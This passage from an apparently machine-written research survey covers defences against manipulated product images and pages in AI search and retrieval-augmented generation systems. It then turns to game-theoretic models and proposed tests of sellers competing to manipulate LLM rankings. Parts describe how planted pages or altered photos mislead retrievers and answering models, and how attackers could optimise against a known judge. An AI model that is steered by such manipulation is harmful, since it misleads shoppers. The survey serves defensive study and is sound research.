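Unlike the other defences, this one slightly improved search when no photo had been planted, raising Recall@1 from 48.4% to 49.9% by demoting natural hubs. It works well against a spammer who wants to appear everywhere but hardly at all against a seller who targets one subject. Few of the sample queries concern that subject, so the seller's photo looks normal for nearly all of them.

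The attackers did not try to evade the correction, so an attacker who knew about it could probably do better. MOOR, the reweighting method tested on SnapBench, also reduces the advantage of hubs, but its tests included no planted images.

Keeping the correction up to date also takes a lot of computation, because a large search engine might need millions of sample queries and would have to compare every new item with them. If it did this only from time to time, new listings would go unchecked until the next update. A variant runs over 100 times faster, but it let the universal hub into the top ten for 45.2% of queries.

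### Checks after retrieval

Shereen and colleagues tested three defences for the retrieval-augmented generation systems they had attacked.

Retrieving five pages instead of one gives the answering VLM other evidence to use. With CLIP as the retriever, this lowered the similarity between the VLM's answer and the attacker's target answer from 1.00 (identical) to −0.05 for attacks on a single query. The similarity rose to 0.57 when the attacker prepared for five pages. That prepared attack still failed with the newer retrievers, ColPali and GME, where the similarity stayed near zero. These tests used only one answering model, SmolVLM. Although the defence can protect the answer, it does not protect the ranking, because a planted page that ranks first stays first when more pages are retrieved.

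A second VLM can judge whether the retrieved page is relevant and whether the answer fits both the question and the page. Two of the three judges tested gave the planted pages relevance scores of 0.02 or less out of 1, while SmolVLM gave them 0.49 to 0.63. When attackers optimised a page against a particular judge, that judge's scores rose to between 0.87 and 1.00, but the other judges' scores did not rise.

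Shereen and colleagues conclude that a judge doesn't make these systems more robust. That seems too strong, because the attacker has to know which judge the system uses, and an operator could keep the judge secret or change it regularly. A more serious limit is that the planted pages were unrelated to the questions. A real running shoe whose altered photo had lifted it from 15th place to first would still be relevant to the search, so a judge of relevance shouldn't reject it. The judge also adds at least one VLM run to each search.

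The third defence rewords the user's question before searching. This did not change how often planted pages ranked first, except in single-query attacks on ColPali, where the rate fell from 60% to 20% (from three successes to one, with five starting images).

### Making the photos look alike

None of these methods addresses a seller who simply makes a photo more attractive. *Visual Persuasion* tests image normalisation, which tries to give competing photos similar backgrounds, lighting and other context before the model chooses between them. Normalisation reduced the advantage of edited photos but did not remove it.

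Some of the remaining advantage may come from edits to the subject itself, which normalisation is meant to preserve. If a seller changes a bag's apparent material or adds a pool to a house, an image editor told to preserve the subject will preserve the false detail too. The editor can also introduce mistakes, and an agent would need to run it on every photo it compares. Making photos look more alike could make the model's choices less consistent, because it has less to base them on and the order of the options may matter more. A seller who knew about normalisation could look for edits that survive it.

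### What a certified bound would guarantee

The experiments above show only that particular attacks failed. A certified bound on rank would prove that no change within a stated budget can lift an item above a certain position, even if the attacker knows everything about the system.

For an embedding model, such a bound could come from a limit on how much the similarity can rise. If a proof shows that no permitted change to item $c$ raises its similarity to query $q$ by more than $\rho$, then

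$$\text{rank}(\tilde c)\;\ge\;1+\big|\{x: s(q,x)>s(q,c)+\rho\}\big|$$

where $\tilde c$ is the altered item and $x$ runs over its rivals. Take the earlier list of four shoes, with similarities of 0.82, 0.79, 0.78 and 0.71. If $\rho$ is 0.05, the last shoe can't get past 0.76 and must stay in fourth place. If $\rho$ is 0.09, it might reach second place but never first. With $\rho$ at 0.12, the bound guarantees nothing.

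Shops with many similar products would therefore need a very small $\rho$, which is difficult to prove for a large encoder. Zhang and colleagues expect certified methods to have the same scaling problems as adversarial training. A listwise reranker would need a different proof, because its ranking depends on the whole prompt.

Shereen and colleagues discuss RobustRAG, a certified method for text in which a language model answers from each retrieved document separately and the answers are then combined, for example by their most common keywords. The guarantee covers the final answer, not the rank of any document, and RobustRAG significantly lowers performance on ordinary data. A guarantee against bounded pixel changes would also not cover a false bestseller badge, which changes part of the photo far more than any such bound allows.

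## Models and simulations of many sellers competing for rank

Most attack experiments change one listing and leave its rivals unchanged. In a real shop, sellers who drop in the ranking can edit their own listings in response, so the first seller's gain may not last. Researchers who study competitive search, in which authors keep changing their documents to rise in a ranking, model this competition as a game and study where the changes lead.

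### The ranking game

The players are sellers or publishers, and each writes a document. In every round, the search engine ranks the documents, and the players see the ranking and one another's documents before they edit again. A player's payoff depends on rank, for example one point for each query on which its document comes first. Players usually don't know the ranking formula, so past rankings are their only evidence about it.

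A Nash equilibrium is a set of listings in which no seller can gain by changing only its own, so sellers who reach one have no reason to keep editing. If none exists, some seller can always gain by changing a listing, and the results may keep shifting for reasons unrelated to shoppers.

An equilibrium is easy to find when sellers compete on a single query. Suppose a listing's score rises as more of its text is about running shoes, up to a peak, and then falls because the ranker penalises repetition. Every seller writes a listing that reaches the peak score, and they tie. If they don't know where the peak is, they can copy the last winner. Raifer and colleagues showed in 2017 that copying is then an equilibrium in a weaker sense, in which each player limits how much it could regret its choice.

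In the ranking contests in *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024), people copied winners. Over ten rounds, 84 students wrote short texts to rank well for three related queries. Texts that lost at least four rounds before winning had gradually become more like the winning texts. Some students could use AI tools, and 24 of the 44 prompts they shared included a previous winner's text. But texts written with AI tools resembled the previous round's texts less than texts written without them did.

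Copying makes search results more alike, and the ranking formula can encourage copying. Reinman, Madmon and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification*, model documents as points in embedding space and give each query several aspects, such as price and colour for a phone. If the engine ranks by average closeness to these aspects, the best position is their mean, so every publisher moves towards it. An engine can instead reward documents for covering aspects that the results above them miss. This makes the results more varied, but in quite a few cases no equilibrium exists, so publishers never stop changing their documents. The team also designed diversified rankers that guarantee an equilibrium.

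Rankers also differ in how large an edit a seller needs to overtake a rival. *Ranking Robustness Under Adversarial Document Manipulations* (Goren, Kurland and colleagues, 2018) tested two older rankers on texts from student contests. Rankings changed less from round to round with stronger regularisation, a training penalty on extreme weights or overly complex rules.

### Why several queries can prevent an equilibrium

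Sellers often want to rank well for more than one query. In Nachimovsky and Raiber's model, a document divides its emphasis among $m$ queries, in shares that add up to at most 1. Its score for a query is highest when that query's share is $p$. With $n$ players who count first places, an equilibrium exists exactly when

$$p\le\frac{1}{\max(\lceil 2m/n\rceil-1,\;1)}$$

For example, suppose two sellers compete for "running shoes", "waterproof shoes" and "wide shoes". The formula gives a limit of 1/2, so no equilibrium exists if the peak is at 0.6. The two queries that a listing emphasises least get at most two thirds of its emphasis between them, and neither gets more than half, so both are below the peak. A rival can give both queries slightly more emphasis and rank first for both, and the first seller can then do the same. If the peak is at 0.5, a listing can give two queries exactly the ideal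 share, and a rival can at best tie on those.

Sellers who always make their best reply may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. The table follows an example from Nachimovsky and Raiber with the peak at 0.5.

| Step | Seller A's emphasis | Seller B's emphasis | First places, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 2 and 1 |
| B replies | 0.3, 0.4, 0 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 0 and 3 |
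| A replies | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | 2 and 1 |
| B replies | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.3 | 1 and 2 |

The last line is the starting position with the sellers swapped and the first and third queries swapped, so the cycle can continue forever. Both sellers could stop at (0.5, 0.5, 0), but neither has a reason to go there first.

The ranker also affects how hard it is for one text to rank first for several queries. In the student contests, at least 65% of winning texts ranked first for all three versions of the same question under an older ranker built on hand-chosen features. Under BERT, a neural ranker, fewer than 9% did. A neural ranker may therefore make it harder for one seller to dominate a topic, and may also give sellers more reason to keep editing.

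### Both sellers pay and neither gains

*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) models two sellers of interchangeable products who can each pay to manipulate an AI search engine. Suppose, for example, that they share a market worth $1,000 a week, and an attack costs $100 a week and works half the time. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, they split a market worth 20% less, because the engine's answers have got worse. The table shows average weekly earnings in dollars, with A's first.

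| | B holds back | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 500, 500 | 250, 650 |
| A attacks | 650, 250 | 375, 375 |

A earns more by attacking whether B refrains ($650 instead of $500) or attacks ($375 instead of $250). The same is true for B. So both attack, and each earns $125 less than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Of that $125, $100 is the cost of the attack and $25 is the average loss from worse answers.

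Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024), in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, found the same pattern on live systems. They asked Bing and Perplexity to recommend one of four competing products and varied how many of the product pages contained manipulative text. A seller gained by manipulating no matter how many rivals already did, but the products ended up with fewer recommendations than when nobody manipulated. Claude 3 Opus, used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks. The products were invented, and the systems have changed since 2024, so the effect sizes are out of date.

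### When repeated play sustains restraint

Sellers who meet every week can punish an attack. Suppose each holds back until the other attacks, and from then on attacks every week. An attacker gains $150 in the first week and loses $125 in every later one. If a dollar due next week is worth $\delta$ today, holding back pays when

$$\delta\ge\frac{T-R}{T-Q}=\frac{650-500}{650-375}\approx0.55$$

where $T$ is the payoff from attacking alone, $R$ from mutual restraint and $Q$ from mutual attack. A milder rule, tit for tat, answers each attack with one attack. It needs a $\delta$ of at least 0.6 here.

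An established shop values next week's dollar at nearly a full dollar, so impatience isn't the main thing that would lead it to attack. But a seller whose account has a 50% chance of closing each week has a $\delta$ of at most 0.5 and would attack. Hu finds that when sellers are unequal, restraint depends on the seller with the most to gain from attacking.

A harder problem is knowing whom to punish. Hu assumes that each seller can see whether the other attacked, but real sellers see only the results, and a rival may have risen because of a better description. Hu acknowledges that this uncertainty would make restraint harder. Restraint would also be harder if the $100 were a single payment for software that works forever, because the required $\delta$ would rise from 0.55 to 0.86.

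Weakening an attack can make sellers more willing to use it in this model. One example has impatient sellers ($\delta=0.7$), an attack that costs 2% of the market, and a market that loses 60% of its value when both attacks succeed. If attacks work 80% of the time, sellers hold back because retaliation would be ruinous. If a defence cuts the success rate to 36%, retaliation does less damage and attacking becomes profitable. This result requires both impatient sellers and an easily damaged market, so it isn't a general argument against defences.

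Hu probably overestimates real success rates. Hu converts StealthRank's average ranks in lists of ten into success rates of 83 to 95%. The same formula would give an attack that did nothing a 50% success rate, because a random target starts in the middle of the list on average. The ranks also come from StealthRank's own prompt, and the attack did far worse under another one.

### As more sellers adopt a method

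*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether legitimate rewriting, such as adding statistics or sounding more authoritative, made a language model cite a document earlier among its sources. Only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area helped significantly with GPT-4o-mini, and none did with Claude 3.5 Haiku. The best method, putting a generated summary at the start of a retail product description, moved the citation an average of 0.36 places earlier. Moving a document to the front of the prompt moved its citation 2.77 places earlier.

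The team then raised the share of competitors using the method from one document in ten to all ten. The average gain per adopter shrank steadily and approached zero at full adoption, which is unavoidable in a complete ranking because ten sellers can't all move up.

Sellers may stay interested even so. Suppose a rewrite raises a listing's chance of ranking above any unrewritten rival from 50% to 54%. A lone adopter's expected rank in a list of ten would then change by the same −0.36. The effects at higher adoption rates are as follows.

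| Adopters out of ten | Rank change for adopters | Rank change for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.36 | +0.04 |
| 5 | −0.20 | +0.20 |
| 9 | −0.04 | +0.36 |
| 10 | 0 | none left |

Adopting the method improves a seller's rank by 0.36 places compared with not adopting it, however many rivals already have. The last seller to adopt only returns to the rank it held before anyone adopted. A method that brings almost no average gain can therefore still be worth buying for every seller. Puerto and colleagues average only over adopters, so their results don't measure what non-adopters lose.

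### An optimiser that reads its rivals

*Beyond the Vacuum* (Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026) measured that loss. The researchers gave a language model five documents per query and measured how much of the answer cited each one, giving earlier sentences more weight. The average score is therefore 20%. They rewrote between zero and four of a document's rivals, which corresponds to adoption rates from 0 to 0.8.

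With gpt-oss-120b writing the answers, an unoptimised document's share was 20.0% when no rivals were rewritten and averaged 18.0% across all five adoption rates. If the decline was steady, its share with four rewritten rivals was about 16%. Documents that used a single method, such as added quotations, fell below 20% at the highest adoption rate, so their publishers had a smaller share than when nobody optimised, much like the two attacking sellers in Hu's model.

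The team's method trains a small model to read the query and all five documents, then choose among 32,768 combinations of 15 rewriting strategies. Its documents averaged 32.6% against unoptimised rivals and 29.9% across all adoption rates, compared with 28.0% and 25.2% for AgenticGEO, the strongest alternative.

Awareness of rivals may not explain the advantage, because most of it existed even when no rival had optimised. On gpt-oss-120b, the lead over AgenticGEO was about 4.7 points with or without competition, and on Llama 3.3 it shrank from 2.8 to 2.3 points under competition. By Sourirajan and colleagues' own averages, their method lost 8% of its share under competition, while a simple rewrite for fluency lost 5%, although they describe their method's decline as the slowest of any.

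In these tests, the rivals also never respond. The target document is always revised last, with the rivals' changes already visible, so its result is probably better than it would be after another round. The new method may also harm readers. A rating of faithfulness to the original source fell from 8.29 for unoptimised documents to 4.90 for the new method, though true additions also lower this rating.

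### What simulated publishers can stand in for

Contests with students are slow and hard to repeat. *CSP* (Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulator in which language models play the publishers. The experimenter chooses the query, the starting text, the ranker, the number of rounds, and each player's model and prompt. In each round, the players see recent rankings and rewrite their texts. The main runs had four or five players, 30 queries and 30 rounds.

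The team compared some of these games with a contest among students that used the same ranker. Both groups made their texts more like the winning ones, but the language models' texts were more similar to one another than the students' were. The models' top-ranked texts received quality grades of 2.3 to 2.7 out of 3, compared with about 2.1 for the students'. The models' texts were slightly less relevant to the queries.

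The most successful student in each game won 2.62 times as often as an average player would, while the most successful language model won 1.4 times as often. Luck alone would produce about 1.4 with four equal players and 30 rounds, so the simulated players seem to have been interchangeable. This isn't surprising, because the players in each game were all the same model with different personas, such as a student or an editor. Among the students, luck over seven rounds would account for only about 1.8, so some were probably better or more motivated.

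Simulated players are useful for comparing rankers under identical conditions and for running more rounds than people would tolerate. They also resemble the growing number of publishers who write with language models. They are a poor guide to how much a dominant seller could gain, because the simulated players are equally skilled and have no costs, customers or reputations to protect. Results also depend on which model plays: with Gemma, only about half of the texts in each ranking were still unique by the end, a much steeper fall than with Llama.

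Prompted models may also be weaker competitors than those a determined publisher would build. In *RLRF*, Mordo, Dekel and colleagues (2025) had a ranker order versions of a text, then trained a language model to favour the highest-ranked versions over the lowest-ranked. The trained models consistently beat prompted ones, including on rankers not used in their training.

### From text to product photos

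These contests and models all involve text, but some of their conclusions depend only on how rankings work, so they should apply to photos too. For example, if ten sellers all improve their photos, there are still only ten places to fill. By the same reasoning as in the adoption table, a seller who changed nothing while nine rivals edited their listings would lose as many places as a lone editor gains. That loss would be between 0.3 and 1.6 places, based on Du and colleagues' ordinary edits and the estimate from *Visual Persuasion*.

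The conflict between queries should also carry over. Many systems give each photo a single embedding, and moving that embedding towards one query can move it away from others. Consistent with this, the 2020 attacks on eBay photos worked much better for one target query than for ten. A shop that accepts several photos per listing and scores each listing by its best-matching photo would weaken this conflict, because each photo could target a different query.

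Copying depends more on the medium. A seller can paste a winner's phrases into a description, but an honest photo has to show the seller's own product. Sellers would probably copy backgrounds, lighting and props, so photos would become similar in style more than in content. Reinman and colleagues assume that every point in embedding space corresponds to a valid document, which is far from true for honest photos of one shoe. Computed noise makes the assumption more realistic, because it can move a photo's embedding far without changing what people see.

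Restraint is probably harder to sustain with photos. Rivals can't easily see computed noise, so they don't know whom to punish. A seller also pays only once for an altered photo, which keeps working until the ranker changes, and one-off costs make restraint harder in Hu's model. But attractive photos that show the product truthfully may not reduce shoppers' trust. If every seller uses them, the main loss could be the money spent on editing.

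### A protocol for testing many sellers

Martinez (2026), in *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, a survey of 45 studies, argues that tests with a single optimiser can't predict what happens once competitors respond. It recommends testing adoption rates of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, and estimating effects on competitors as well as on the adopter, which Pinterest's test of its own optimisation did not do. The evidence above suggests the following design for a shop that ranks photos and text:

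1. **Equal budgets.** Give every seller the same editing tools, computing time, number of trial searches and limit on pixel changes. Include a placebo group whose edits are equally large but not optimised.
2. **Several adoption rates.** Choose at random which sellers in each list may optimise. Repeat every ranking with the candidates in several random orders, using the same orders at each adoption rate.
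3. **Direct effects and effects on rivals.** Let $a_k$ be the average rank of a listing that adopts when $k$ others do, and $h_k$ the average rank of one that holds out. Report both

$$\text{direct effect}=a_k-h_k,\qquad\text{effect on rivals}=h_k-h_0$$

In the example with a 54% chance, the direct effect is −0.36 at every adoption rate, while the effect on the remaining seller reaches +0.36 when nine rivals adopt. An average over adopters alone would not show either result.

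4. **Repeated rounds.** Show sellers the new ranking and let them edit again, in a random order so that nobody always moves last. Ten rounds would match the student contests, but a simulation should run longer and record whether the edits stop, cycle or continue.
5. **Relevance to the shopper.** Have people judge how well the top products fit the query before the first round and after the last, and check edited listings for false claims. Without this, a contest that improves every description looks the same as one that fills the page with lies.
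6. **A held-out ranker.** Let sellers practise on one ranker and measure the final results on another as well. A gain on both suggests that the edits exploit something the rankers share, or that the listings really improved, and the relevance judgements can help to tell these apart.

The test should start from the whole catalogue rather than a fixed list of ten. Martinez describes an experiment, SAGEO Arena, in which rewriting the body text of pages reduced their presence in the top 20 search results by about 9%. A test that started with pages already on the shortlist would not have detected this drop.

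It also needs enough lists, because listings that compete in the same list aren't independent observations. Puerto and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.47 places for their best method. With that spread, detecting a rank change of −0.36 four times out of five would take about 130 lists at each adoption rate, measuring one adopter per list.
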